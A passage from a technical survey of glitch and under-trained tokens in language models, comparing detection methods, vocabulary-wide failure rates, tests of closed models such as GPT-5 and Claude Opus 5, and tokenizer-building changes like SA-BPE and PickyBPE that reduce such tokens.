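The classifier is limited by its labels, which record only whether the model failed one particular request. It therefore learns to find the tokens that fail that request, even if they make up a fifth of the vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues also drew the normal tokens at random, which weakens the comparison between the two groups. Failing tokens may more often be symbols or foreign text, which could produce different activations even if the model had learned them well. Comparing each failing token with a normal one of the same script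 and length would show how much of the difference remains.

### Following the model's uncertainty

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, search for tokens that leave the model unsure what to write. Their prompt asks the model to repeat a string and supplies the answer up to the point where the token should appear. They then calculate the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability over the vocabulary *V*:

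$$H(t) = -\sum_{v \in V} P(v \mid h(t)) \, \log P(v \mid h(t))$$

Here *h*(*t*) is the hidden state produced by a prompt containing token *t*. The entropy (using natural logarithms) is about 0.06 if the model gives one token a probability of 99% and another 1%, and about 1.39 if it gives four tokens 25% each.

Calculating this for every token would mean running the model on the whole vocabulary, so GlitchMiner estimates it. The search starts at one token, *t*₀, normally the one with the shortest embedding. The program calculates the token's entropy and the gradient of that entropy with respect to the embedding *e*, and uses them to estimate the entropy of the 32 nearest tokens:

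$$\hat{H}(t) \approx H(t_0) + \nabla_e H(t_0)^{\top} (e_t - e_{t_0})$$

This estimate assumes that entropy changes linearly, which is accurate only close to the starting point. Wu and colleagues found that the search got clearly worse when they estimated over the whole vocabulary instead of the neighbourhood. The program then tests the eight tokens with the highest estimates, moves to the one with the highest true entropy and starts again, skipping every token it has already tested. A token counts as a glitch token only if the model fails to repeat it with this prompt and with two others, adapted from GlitchHunter and from Land and Bartolo.

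Wu and colleagues compared three methods on ten models. The table shows the number of glitch tokens among the first 1,000 tokens each method proposed, which they call Detected@1000. Magikarp is Land and Bartolo's method, which ranks tokens using the model's weights.

| Model | GlitchHunter | Magikarp | GlitchMiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25 | 664 | 568 |
| Llama 2 7B | 61 | 100 | 319 |
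| Qwen2.5 7B | 75 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2 7B | 96 | 999 | 1,000 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 23 | 678 | 744 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29 | 623 | 775 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 20 | 393 | 396 |
| Phi-3 mini | 26 | 398 | 404 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 6 | 110 | 219 |
| Mistral Nemo | 48 | 574 | 695 |
| Average | 40.9 | 553.9 | 612.0 |

GlitchMiner found 10.5% more glitch tokens than Magikarp on average, but all of that advantage came from Llama 2, Gemma 2 9B and the two Mistral models. The two methods were almost level on the Phi models. On Llama 3.1, Magikarp found 96 more, but when the limit rose to 2,000 tokens, GlitchMiner found 1,164 and Magikarp 935. The Qwen models failed on nearly every token that either method proposed, so the measure can't distinguish the two methods there.

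GlitchMiner needs more computation to achieve these gains. It has to run the model and calculate gradients throughout the search, whereas Magikarp's ranking needs only the embedding matrices. For a model like Phi-3 mini, six more tokens out of 1,000 would hardly justify the extra computation.

GlitchHunter's scores are surprisingly low. Li and colleagues reported that it found 1,494 glitch tokens in the same Llama 2 chat model with no false positives, but in this comparison only 61 of its first 1,000 proposals counted as glitch tokens. Different definitions explain at least part of the gap. Li and colleagues counted a token if the model failed any of three tasks, one of which was counting the token's letters, while Wu and colleagues counted it only if the model failed three separate requests to repeat it. The way Wu and colleagues turned GlitchHunter's groups into a ranked list may also have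 affected its scores.

Entropy is also an imperfect sign of failure. ChatGPT answered "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp" so reliably that the entropy of its prediction must have been quite low, and a search for high entropy would tend to miss an error like that. Glitch tokens had higher average entropy than normal tokens in all ten models, so the approach works for typical cases. But the comparison didn't include a test of any full vocabulary, so Detected@1000 can't show how many confident errors each method missed.

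### Testing the whole vocabulary

In *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) introduced GlitchQuiz, a test they modelled loosely on how people learn a language. It again uses repetition, spelling and counting, but with more varied prompts. They report that it detects more glitch tokens than existing methods. This is partly due to how the test defines a glitch token, since giving tokens more ways to fail will usually flag more of them.

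*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same team, applied the three tasks to every vocabulary entry of ten models, including recent ones such as Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B, to prepare for a repair method. The team set the temperature to 0 and turned off Qwen's optional reasoning mode. They labelled an entry a glitch token if the model failed to return exactly the same bytes, list all the characters in the right order or give the right count.

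Every token can be tested, without first using a clustering or ranking method to choose which ones to examine. Qwen3.8-27B has 248,320 rows in its embedding matrix, so asking three questions about each takes about 745,000 prompts.

The labels are crude, though, because a token that makes the model miscount by one letter gets the same label as one that makes it produce nonsense. Tang and colleagues describe the classification as fully reproducible because they fix the temperature and random seed. That only means the same question gets the same answer, and a different wording could still change the label.

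When preparing repairs, Tang and colleagues gave each glitch token twelve further tests with different wording, and never changed a token that failed all twelve. On Qwen3.8-27B, with the most permissive setting, they stored replacements for 94.8% of the glitch tokens, so at least that share must have passed one or more of the twelve tests before any repair. This is weak evidence that the model knew the tokens, because some of the tests are easy to pass by luck, such as choosing the longer of two strings.

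### Is it 1% or 19% of the vocabulary?

Land and Bartolo estimated that 0.1% to 1% of a typical vocabulary is severely under-trained. Tang and colleagues found that glitch tokens made up 11.9% of Qwen3.8-27B's vocabulary and 19.5% of Mistral 7B's, with the other eight models in between.

We first check whether spelling and counting inflate the higher figures. An appendix to *GlitchPatch* recounts the glitch tokens with one or two of the tasks left out. We calculated the percentages below from those counts.

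| Model | Fails repetition | Fails repetition or spelling | Fails any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1% | 12.9% | 17.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.8% | 10.5% | 12.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 9.0% | 13.4% | 18.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.3% | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.8% | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 9.6% | 13.8% | 19.5% |
| Average of all ten models | 8.1% | 11.6% | 14.9% |

Leaving out the counting test removes about a fifth of the glitch tokens, and leaving out the spelling test as well removes nearly another quarter of the original total. But 8.1% of tokens still fail plain repetition, about eight times the highest rate in Land and Bartolo's range. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from how each study defines repeating a token.

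Llama 2 7B shows this best, because four groups tested it with four different methods:

| Test | Entries that failed | Share of the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Probability below 1% on all of Land and Bartolo's prompts (639 candidates tested) | 20 | 0.06% |
| Three failed requests for repetition (first 2,000 tokens from GlitchMiner) | 532 | at least 1.7% |
| Any failure in repetition, spelling or counting, with worked examples (GlitchHunter study) | about 2,300 | 7% |
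| One plain request for repetition (GlitchProber study) | 6,425 | 20% |

The third figure is calculated from the recall that Li and colleagues reported, and the last three rows are for the chat version of the model. The highest count is 320 times the lowest, even though the vocabulary is the same. Land and Bartolo tested only their top 2% of candidates, but this explains little of the gap, because testing OLMo's whole vocabulary confirmed few additional tokens.

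In the last two rows, Li and colleagues gave the model three chances to fail and Zhang and colleagues gave it only one, yet the single request produced almost three times as many failures. Li and colleagues' prompts included worked examples and the start of the answer, which evidently prevented many mistakes. If the model can copy a token after seeing an example, it has learned at least something about that token.

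The studies also differ in which entries they count. Land and Bartolo leave out unreachable entries and partial characters. Tang and colleagues include partial characters and, if the bytes don't form valid text, ask the model to list and count the bytes, which is an unusual task for any model. Their total for Qwen3.8-27B also includes the 243 padding rows, which would add less than 1% to the number of glitch tokens. Partial characters could add more.

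Some of the failing tokens are common. Li and colleagues found that their glitch tokens make up between 2% and 3.4% of the text, on average, in three public collections of instructions and chats. For Vicuna-13B's glitch tokens in the Alpaca collection, the share was 6.7%. This shows that the definition includes common tokens, but not that the typical glitch token is common, because a few very common ones could account for most of the share. One example is "wurden", an everyday German word for "were". Llama 2 13B changed it to "werden", a form of the same verb, which it could hardly have done if it had not learned the word.

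Missing training data alone is hard to accept as the explanation for most of the failures. If it were the cause, models with the same vocabulary and training data should fail on nearly the same tokens. Llama 2 7B and 13B share both, but had only 1,070 glitch tokens in common, which Li and colleagues give as an overlap of 34%. Model size can also affect the results of the strict test, as it did with Gemma 2B and 7B.

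The broader failures can still cause problems in practice. Tang and colleagues tested 2,000 of their glitch tokens for each of five models on three more practical tasks: answering a question about a name, copying text exactly and completing an identifier in computer code. The models failed at least one task for 70.7% of the tokens. Without the same test on normal tokens, it is hard to tell how much of this is due to the tokens rather than the tasks.

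The lower range is the better estimate of how many tokens are severely under-trained, though it comes from models from 2024 and earlier. The 12% to 19.5% figures estimate how many vocabulary entries cause at least one mistake in three short exercises. The repetition figures of about 7% to 10% are the most relevant to how often a current model miscopies a single entry, but the Llama 2 results suggest that a few examples in the prompt would lower them a lot.

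### Does miscounting letters show under-training?

A model can use a word with the right meaning and grammar yet be unable to report how many letters the word has, since ordinary text rarely mentions word length. Some of the errors that Li and colleagues list involve very familiar strings. GPT-3.5 spelled "hierarchy" as "hypherarchy", and Llama 2 13B counted 11 characters in "findViewById", a common Android function name that has 12.

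Tang and colleagues defend the counting test by pointing out that at least 80% to 88% of each vocabulary passes it. They argue that failures would be more widespread if the models couldn't count. That is a fair reply to the claim that the test measures nothing about the token. But a token can be hard to count for reasons other than a lack of training, such as being long or containing repeated symbols.

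Comparing large and small models helps here. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B use the same vocabulary, as do Gemma 4 E4B and 31B.

| Model | Fails repetition | Fails only counting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11,733 | 5,447 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10,049 | 2,390 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 23,464 | 13,135 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 21,740 | 6,485 |

In both families, the larger model has about half as many counting-only failures as the smaller one, but only 14% and 7% fewer repetition failures. If the models in each family had similar training data, the tokens were about equally rare for both, so the improvement must come mostly from the larger model's greater ability. Counting therefore seems to measure a model's general ability at least as much as how well it has learned the token.

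Another result from Tang and colleagues suggests the same. As a comparison for their repair method, they replaced each glitch token in the input with its separate characters or bytes and repeated the three tests. Only 48% to 54% of the tokens then passed, depending on the model. The glitch token's input embedding couldn't have caused the remaining failures, because the token was no longer in the input. However, text split into single letters is itself unusual input for a model and may have caused new errors.

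A miscount alone is therefore poor evidence of under-training. It is stronger evidence if the error is large, as when text-davinci-003 counted four characters in "Smartstocks", or if the model also fails to repeat the token and the weights look untrained.

### Failures that appear only in pairs

These tests all examine one token at a time, but two tokens that pass alone can still fail together. Tang and colleagues found this while choosing replacements for glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B, even though every replacement token had passed all three tests. The repair worked for 81.7% of the glitch tokens when they chose sequences using only the single-token results, and for 87.5% when they also considered how often neighbouring tokens failed as a pair.

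Partial characters are more exposed to this problem because they depend on the next token to complete them. The character 稲, for example, consists of the bytes E7, A8 and B2. A token for the first two bytes could be followed by any of 64 final bytes, each making a different character. If nearly all the training examples used a few of those endings, the model may handle the token well with them and fail with the others. Both tokens in a pair that fails can be common, so their embeddings would look fully trained.

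*Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies combinations of this kind. An improbable bigram is a pair of neighbouring incomplete tokens that would almost never appear together in normal text. Tang and colleagues cite this work among studies in which models coped with, or even benefited from, the same text being split into different tokens. That fits the idea that the pair of tokens causes the fault, rather than the characters they spell.

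Land and Bartolo's procedure can't find these pairs, because it removes partial characters before the prompting begins. Testing their bytes one token at a time, as Tang and colleagues do, would miss them as well. A search for pairs can start with the tokenizer, using the same check as for single tokens:

$$\mathrm{encode}(\mathrm{decode}([\,i, j\,])) = [\,i, j\,]$$

Only pairs that pass the check can occur in ordinary text. The number of candidates still grows quickly with the number of entries. If 500 entries end partway through a character and another 500 begin partway through one, there are 1,000 tokens to test singly but 250,000 possible pairs. The check would remove many of these pairs without running the model, and prioritizing pairs from different scripts would be a sensible way to shorten the rest of the list.

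## Testing models whose weights are closed

Most leading commercial models are available only through a chat window or an API, so outsiders can't rank their tokens by their embeddings. They can still prompt the models with suspicious strings. How well they can choose those strings depends on what else the company has published.

### What each kind of access allows

If the tokenizer is public, a tester can list the vocabulary, look for fragments that are likely to be under-trained, and check that a string in a prompt is a single token. The tokenizer does not record how often each token appeared in the model's training data.

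Testers can rank the candidates by the weights of an open model that has the same vocabulary. The ranking is only a guide to the closed model, though a better one if the same company trained both models.

A tester who has only a chat window may not know which tokenizer the model uses. An odd reply could also come from a content filter or a system prompt, the instructions that a company places before the conversation. An API usually lets the tester leave out the system prompt and see how many tokens each request used.

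| What the tester has | Where the candidates come from | What repeated failure supports |
|---|---|---|
| A public tokenizer | Fragments and odd long entries | The token is faulty in this model, for an unknown reason |
| A public tokenizer and an open model that shares it | Entries that look untrained in the open model | The token is faulty, and under-training is a likely cause |
| Only a chat window | Strings that failed in other models | The string causes trouble, but it may not be one token |

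None of these tests can prove that a token never occurred in training. Passing one can be more informative than failing it, because the model doesn't receive a token's letters. If it correctly translates an obscure phrase encoded as a single token, it must have learned something about that token.

### Tests of older models in 2024

In 2024, Land and Bartolo tested closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral by asking each to reformat Python code so that every item in a list had its own line. The prompt described the items as passwords and warned that any change would break the application. Each item contained a suspicious token, sometimes after a label such as "Mistral:", which kept the token away from the opening quotation mark, where a model might drop the token's leading space. Other prompts also worked, but this one avoided false positives more clearly.

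Researchers tested OpenAI's models using a public tokenizer and a list of tokens that had already failed in open models with the same vocabulary. Every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o mishandled many of these tokens, including " ForCanBeConverted" and "useRalative". Some models wrote a different string and then failed to distinguish it from the original, and others began to repeat themselves. GPT-4o, which had a new vocabulary, had trouble with phrases from Chinese advertisements, and one character apparently made it end its output.

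Anthropic had published a tokenizer for Claude 2. Land and Bartolo searched it for long entries contained in even longer ones, such as "TrileptonPatTuple" in "TrileptonPatTupleMC". Some of these caused problems in Claude 2.1, but none did in the Claude 3 models. Anthropic noted that the published tokenizer was not accurate for Claude 3, so those models may have had different glitch tokens that this search missed.

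The Mistral results gave clues about the models' origins. Mistral's "medium" model failed on strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2, which is consistent with a leaked early version that had suggested the model came from Llama 2 70B. The "large" model failed on tokens typical of Mistral's open models and occasionally produced control markers that later appeared in the tokenizer of another Mistral model.

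Land and Bartolo give example replies for these models, not failure rates, and all the models are now more than two years old.

### Chinese spam phrases in ten OpenAI models

Zhang and colleagues measured how often models fail on the spam phrases in GPT-4o's vocabulary. They asked ten OpenAI models to explain each phrase and to repeat it, then did the same with normal Chinese entries. DeepSeek-V3 graded the explanations, and a repetition counted as correct only if it matched the phrase exactly. Nine of the models use GPT-4o's vocabulary, while GPT-4-turbo uses an older one, so its tokenizer splits the same phrases into smaller pieces.

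| Model | Normal entries explained | Spam entries explained | Normal entries repeated | Spam entries repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo (older vocabulary) | 86.1% | 72.2% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 43.7% | 96.0% | 54.2% |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 81.8% | 47.9% | 97.1% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2% | 46.2% | 96.7% | 51.7% |
| o4-mini | 91.4% | 39.7% | 92.6% | 36.8% |
| Average of the nine newer models | 87.3% | 37.4% | 93.8% | 44.8% |

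GPT-4-turbo repeated every phrase, so the meaning of the phrases can't by itself explain why newer models failed on more than half of them. This is good evidence that the single tokens cause the failures.

The newer models' explanation scores averaged 50 percentage points lower on spam than on normal entries. GPT-4-turbo's score was also lower, by 14 points, presumably because some of the phrases are obscure. Subtracting those 14 points leaves about 36 that could be due to the tokens, though the models differ in other ways too.

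The newer models also tended to answer one spam phrase with another. Zhang and colleagues think the models learned to associate the phrases because they appear together in the pre-training text. But models may also confuse untrained tokens with each other, so this behaviour alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Using gpt-oss to test GPT-5

OpenAI's two gpt-oss models have public weights, and their vocabulary includes the entries that GPT-5 uses. Lennart Finke used these models to choose tokens for tests of GPT-5 in *What does GPT-OSS tell us about OpenAI's training data?* (September 2025).

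Finke first measured the length of every row in gpt-oss's embedding matrix. About 936 rows had lengths of around 2. Most were reserved entries or bytes that valid text never uses. One exception was entry 20373, a five-byte sequence that seems to mix two encodings. The first two bytes encode 境 in an older Chinese encoding, and the last three encode 门 in UTF-8. Together the characters mean "border gate".

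Finke then looked at the longest vectors. Among English tokens, these included " accordingly" (246.7) and " code" (243.7). Among tokens with characters outside basic English text, many of the longest were Chinese gambling and pornography phrases, with lengths of around 200. The longest also included words in Abkhaz, a language of the Caucasus, and some Thai phrases about football.

GPT-5 had trouble with some of these unusual entries. When Finke asked it to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it replied with a Malayalam word for "people". The meanings are close, so GPT-5 had probably learned something about the Abkhaz word even though it couldn't copy it.

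For the main test, Finke took the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest vectors and asked five models to translate each one into English and name its language. Each model had four attempts per token. Finke accepted Japanese as well as Chinese, since a few of the strings could be either. These are the totals from the published results, which list 49 rows:

| Model | Correct 4 times | Correct 2 or 3 times | Correct once | Never correct |
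|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18 | 10 | 2 | 19 |
| GPT-5 mini | 4 | 6 | 7 | 32 |
| GPT-5 nano | 8 | 10 | 3 | 28 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12 | 12 | 6 | 19 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 6 | 7 | 26 |

All five models answered correctly every time on two entries, one of which was 铁血网, the name of a Chinese nationalist and military website. On 11 others, no model ever answered correctly. Claude 4, which has a different tokenizer, was correct every time.

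Finke concluded that the tokens the models recognised were in their training data, and that many of the others probably were not. A correct translation is good evidence for the first conclusion, because the model could have learned the token's meaning only in training. Correctly naming the language is weaker evidence, because Chinese is an easy guess.

The second conclusion is much less secure. If a model answers correctly a quarter of the time, it will still fail all four attempts fairly often:

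$$0.75^4 \approx 0.32$$

A model can also fail on a token that did occur in training, and the vectors suggest that this happened here.

### Why did failing tokens have long vectors?

Finke expected the unused spam tokens to have short vectors like the reserved entries, and was surprised to find that they were about a hundred times longer. Each vector in gpt-oss has 2,880 numbers, so the typical size of a number in an unused row and in a spam row is

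$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{2880}} \approx 0.04 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{200}{\sqrt{2880}} \approx 3.7$$

The most likely explanation is that the spam tokens did occur in training. The parameter counts in OpenAI's model card imply that gpt-oss has separate input and output embeddings, and in such a model an unseen token's input embedding can't grow during training. This explanation assumes that all input embeddings started with similar lengths and that OpenAI didn't replace any of them later.

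The models may still have learned little about what the phrases mean. A phrase that nearly always appears in a list of similar advertisements gives a model many training updates but few clues to its meaning. Zhang and colleagues' idea that the phrases were common in pre-training and rare afterwards is also consistent with this. The objectionable words that *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* reports in a small Qwen model may be similar, since they also seem to have been common in training.

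Hacker News commenters, in a thread copied on the site frontpage, questioned Finke's account of the short vectors. One noted that developers often exempt embeddings from weight decay. Another suggested that the unused rows might never have moved from their starting values. If so, Finke's proposal to estimate how many training steps OpenAI ran from the lengths of those rows wouldn't work. Neither objection explains the long vectors.

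### Did the phrases come from GitHub?

Finke noticed that the recognised phrases often had more search results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Some projects there contain spam, and others contain lists of phrases for moderators to block. The rank correlation between the number of search results and the number of correct answers was 0.448.

This moderate correlation is weak evidence that OpenAI's training data included those GitHub pages. A phrase that is common on GitHub is probably common elsewhere too, as Finke acknowledged. Comparing the scores with search results from other sites would help show whether a phrase's frequency on GitHub predicts them better than its general popularity does.

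Several Hacker News readers also objected to the claim that GPT-5 was trained on phrases "from adult websites". The test shows at most that the phrases were in the training data. They could have come from block lists, hacked websites or pages that exist only to advertise other sites.

Another reader found many of the English translations badly wrong and worried that the scores were unreliable too. For example, Finke had translated 无码 as "no code" when it means "uncensored" in this context, and corrected the mistake after a reader pointed it out. It isn't clear how much the scores depended on these translations.

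### Identifying a hidden model

A model's wrong answers can help identify it, as the replies to " SolidGoldMagikarp" did in 2023. The base model code-davinci-002 often answered with both "distribute" and "disperse", while the tuned GPT-3.5 models each kept to one of the two. OpenAI's instruction-following models outside the GPT-3.5 family behaved quite differently, so the answers linked the tuned models to code-davinci-002 as their likely base.

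This works only if the tokenizer has an entry for the string. If the tokenizer is unknown, a tester can count tokens instead. In February 2026, *Identifying Pony Alpha* (davedean, 2026) used token counts to investigate whether an anonymous model was the forthcoming GLM-5. The idea is that companies can't easily hide their tokenizers and don't change them often.

A tester can use token counts to tell two tokenizers apart. For example, " SolidGoldMagikarp" is one token in GPT-2's vocabulary and five in GPT-4's. If a tester sends 100 copies of the string and then 200, the second request should use 100 more tokens with GPT-2's tokenizer and 500 more with GPT-4's. Comparing two requests cancels out any fixed number of tokens that the service adds to each.

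Glitch tokens can sometimes distinguish models that share a tokenizer, which token counts can't do. In Finke's test, GPT-5 was right all four times on 北京赛车女郎 ("Beijing racing girls"), while gpt-oss-120b was wrong all four times. Identifying a model reliably would require more attempts and more tokens. One Hacker News reader warned that a company could train its model to imitate another model's mistakes.

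### Avoiding false alarms

The simplest test is to ask the model to repeat a string. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (Willison, 2025) gives a system prompt that instructs the model to output only the string. This test exposed " Nameeee", which the DeepSeek models interpreted as either an emoji or a mathematical expression.

A wrong answer to a prompt like this is a reason to investigate further, and a few checks rule out most false alarms:

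- **Confirm that the string is one token in the full prompt.** A quotation mark or a missing space can change how the tokenizer splits it. If the tokenizer isn't public, token counts can help. *SmartyHeaderCode* leaves out tokens with punctuation altogether, because the model may not be able to tell where a string like `("");` starts and stops.
- **Vary the spacing.** If one token is at fault, a small change that splits it should usually cure the problem. When someone asked text-davinci-003 about "TheNitrome", it started to describe curry. With a space after "The", it correctly described Nitrome as a game developer.
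- **Try a model with another tokenizer.** If it fails in the same way, the string or the question may simply be difficult. GPT-4-turbo served this purpose for Zhang and colleagues, and Claude 4 for Finke. A Hacker News reader also reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro handled most of Finke's examples.
- **Test some normal tokens too.** The newer OpenAI models in Zhang and colleagues' study failed to repeat about 6% of the normal Chinese entries, so a single failure means little.

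The test strings also have to match the model's tokenizer. The security-testing program garak comes with six versions of a repetition request and a fixed list of strings, most of them from GPT-2's vocabulary. According to its documentation, the strings should cause trouble in models with the same tokenizer. If a model with a newer tokenizer passes, the rare entries in its own vocabulary are still untested.

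### The Claude Opus 5 reports

Published tests of closed models from 2026 are rare, and the most discussed case probably doesn't involve a glitch token. In July 2026, users found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 gave strange replies to certain short prompts. The forum post *Opus 5 Glitch Text* describes one such prompt, the words "see the below" followed by a line of dashes. Opus 5 often replied with text that looked like another user's message or an entire conversation, instead of asking what was missing.

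The post's author first suspected that Opus 5 was leaking other people's prompts, but later decided that it was continuing a prompt that looked unfinished. A request such as "see the story below" produced a story. When the author asked where the text had come from, Opus 5 consistently attributed it to the user.

Other people had mixed success reproducing the effect. One saw it in about 70% of attempts, while another failed more than 30 times on Anthropic's website but succeeded through the API. Users also reported it in Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable.

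A blogger studied a related prompt, three dashes with nothing else, in about 1,370 API calls. The post, Austin's Nerdy Things' *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -” and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer*, reports the average length of the replies to several short inputs:

| Input | Average reply, in tokens |
|---|---|
| `##` | 1,849 |
| Ten dashes | 1,399 |
| Three dashes | 1,326 |
| Three underscores | 666 |
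| Two dashes | 96 |
| One dash | 91 |
| "hi" | 34 |

The inputs that caused long replies are Markdown marks for headings and dividers. These marks are extremely common online, so under-training is an unlikely cause. One or two dashes, which don't make a divider, usually got a normal reply.

Another test gave more direct evidence that the model was continuing a document. The blogger sent three dashes and the line "layout: post", which is how many blog files begin. Some replies started with "_id:" or "_title:", which would turn the user's last word into "post_id:" or "post_title:". By contrast, when the blogger cut off an ordinary sentence mid-word, Opus 5 noticed the cut in all 12 attempts.

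The system prompt also made a large difference. With no system prompt, Opus 5 wrote a document in 7 to 10 of every 12 attempts. A prompt stating that it was chatting with a user through a messaging interface reduced this to 0 of 24. The prompt "You are a helpful assistant" was not enough, and with reasoning mode off the model still wrote a document in 9 of 12 attempts.

The study's weaknesses are that the blogger ran it in a single day, many of the groups are small, and Opus 5 itself ran the tests and drafted the analysis. But the main effect appeared on both Amazon's service and Anthropic's API, and the blogger published the raw replies.

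The checks for false alarms also suggest that a glitch token is not the cause. "See the below" consists of ordinary words, and several different marks cause similar behaviour, so no single token can be responsible for all of it. The reports also don't mention any trouble copying the words or dashes. A comparison with another tokenizer is still missing, because Opus 4.8 and Fable may use the same one as Opus 5. Sending the same prompts to another company's model, without a system prompt, would show whether the behaviour is specific to Claude.

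## Preventing under-trained tokens when a model is built

A vocabulary is difficult to replace after training because the model has learned an embedding for each entry. A developer can rebuild it before training, and most of the useful precautions require few resources compared with the training run. Some need only better data or a simple count, while others change the BPE algorithm.

### Matching and cleaning the data

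A developer can start by building the tokenizer from a sample of the text that the model will train on. The best evidence that this helps is the earlier comparison between Pythia and OLMo, where the model with mismatched data had almost thirteen times as many confirmed under-trained tokens. The extra work is mostly planning, because the developer has to settle the mix of languages, code and web pages before building the tokenizer, and rebuild the tokenizer if the mix later changes a lot.

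Land and Bartolo also recommend preprocessing the tokenizer's training data, the model's training data and user input in the same way. They mention carriage returns and the names of control markers as details to check. The simplest way to match the two training sets is to clean the whole collection once and then draw the tokenizer's sample from it. The deployed system then has to apply the same cleaning to user input.

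Sampling the tokenizer's training data from the model's training data isn't enough to prevent under-trained tokens. Chizhov and colleagues built their ordinary BPE tokenizer for code from 36,052 files drawn at random from the 14.4 million used to train the model, and the model still failed on nearly all the candidate under-trained tokens they tested. A sample of 1 file in 400 gives any repetitive file in it far too much weight. A larger sample reduces this distortion but makes the tokenizer slower to build.

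### Limiting what one document can add

Land and Bartolo suggested a limit on how much one document can add to a pair's count, but did not test it. If the pair (*x*, *y*) occurs *n* times in document *d* and the limit is *c*, the count becomes

$$C(x,y) = \sum_d \min\big(n_d(x,y),\, c\big)$$

Suppose one string occurs 5,000 times in a single file and another occurs once in each of 5,000 files. Ordinary BPE gives them the same priority. If each file can add at most 10 to a string's count, the first string counts 10 times and the second still counts 5,000 times.

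Chizhov and colleagues tested a related idea, Source-Attributed BPE (SA-BPE), which lowers a pair's priority if it comes from few sources. Their sources are code repositories, the folders in which programmers keep whole projects. They multiply a pair's frequency *F* by the logarithm of the number of repositories *R* that contain it. If each file in the example belongs to a different repository, the rules give these scores:

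| Rule | 5,000 uses in one file | One use in each of 5,000 files |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary count | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| At most 10 per file | 10 | 5,000 |
| *F* × log(*R* + 1) | 3,466 | 42,587 |
| *F* × log *R* | 0 | 42,586 |

The last rule scores any string found in only one repository as zero, since the logarithm of 1 is zero. It also removes many fragments. A longer string can't occur in more repositories than its parts do, so when the rule blocks a project's odd name, it also blocks every longer string that contains that name.

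Chizhov and colleagues trained a 100-million-parameter model with each version of the tokenizer and tested 646 candidates from each. They also counted how many of the 32,768 entries were useful for code from repositories newer than the training data. *L* is the number of programming languages in which a pair occurs.

| Rule for choosing merges | Confirmed under-trained | Entries used in new code |
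|---|---|---|
| *F* (ordinary BPE) | 640 | 29,240 |
| *F* × log(*R* + 1) | 202 | 30,876 |
| *F* × log *R* | 72 | 31,066 |
| *F*, skipping pairs in fewer than 4 languages | 52 | 31,416 |
| *F* × log *R* × *L* | 44 | 31,567 |

This is the strongest direct evidence for any change to BPE, because the researchers prompted the trained models instead of only inspecting the vocabulary. The improvement is probably larger than the table shows, because the ordinary tokenizer's list of candidates ended too soon. The best version also encoded new code in about 0.5% fewer tokens. Most of the remaining faulty tokens were pieces of common words, such as "OOLEAN" and "trieve".

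Building the vocabulary takes slightly more work because the program has to record which repositories contain each pair, but the finished tokenizer works like any other BPE tokenizer and is just as fast. Setting a fixed minimum takes more care. In a test on Python code, requiring each pair to occur in at least 20 repositories raised the number of steps from 32,508 to 57,570, and a minimum of 30 left too few pairs to fill the vocabulary.

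Chizhov and colleagues tested only code. For ordinary text, they suggest that documents, books or collections could serve as sources, without the language factor. A limit per document would probably not have kept " SolidGoldMagikarp" out of GPT-2's vocabulary, because the username occurs in a huge number of documents if each Reddit post counts as one. Counting websites instead would give the username a score near zero. Gambling spam that recurs on thousands of sites would still get through, and only cleaning the data can remove it.

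### Removing fragments with PickyBPE and Scaffold-BPE

Better data does little about pieces like " practition", which BPE needs as a step towards longer words. Chizhov, Arnett and colleagues (2024), in *BPE Gets Picky*, introduced PickyBPE, which removes such pieces while it builds the vocabulary. Each time it merges two tokens, it calculates the share of each token's current occurrences that the merge uses up:

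$$\mathrm{IoS}(x_1 \mid x_1, x_2) = \frac{f(x_1, x_2)}{f(x_1)}$$

When PickyBPE merges a pair of tokens, it divides the pair's frequency by the first token's frequency just before the merge. This share is called "intersection over self". If it reaches a chosen threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.9, PickyBPE removes the first token and splits its remaining occurrences back into smaller pieces.

In the earlier invented example, " practition" occurs 10,000 times when BPE creates it. The merge with "ers" uses 6,000 of these, and the merge with "er" uses 3,990 of the remaining 4,000:

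$$\frac{6{,}000}{10{,}000} = 0.6, \qquad \frac{3{,}990}{4{,}000} = 0.9975$$

With a threshold of 0.9, PickyBPE keeps the fragment after the first merge and removes it after the second. It can also restore a removed token if that token again becomes one of the most frequent candidates. It records merges and removals in order, and the finished tokenizer applies them in that order to new text.

*Scaffold-BPE* (Lian, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses a rule with no adjustable threshold. After each merge, it compares the remaining count of each of the two original tokens with the count of the most frequent pair still waiting to be merged. If a token is now rarer than that pair, it becomes a scaffold token, which the tokenizer can use internally but never passes to the model.

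This rule acts sooner on " practition". The merge with "ers" leaves 4,000 occurrences of the fragment, while the next pair in the queue probably occurs almost 6,000 times, so the fragment becomes a scaffold token. It returns to the vocabulary when the counts in the queue fall to 4,000, and becomes a scaffold token again when the merge with "er" leaves only 10 occurrences.

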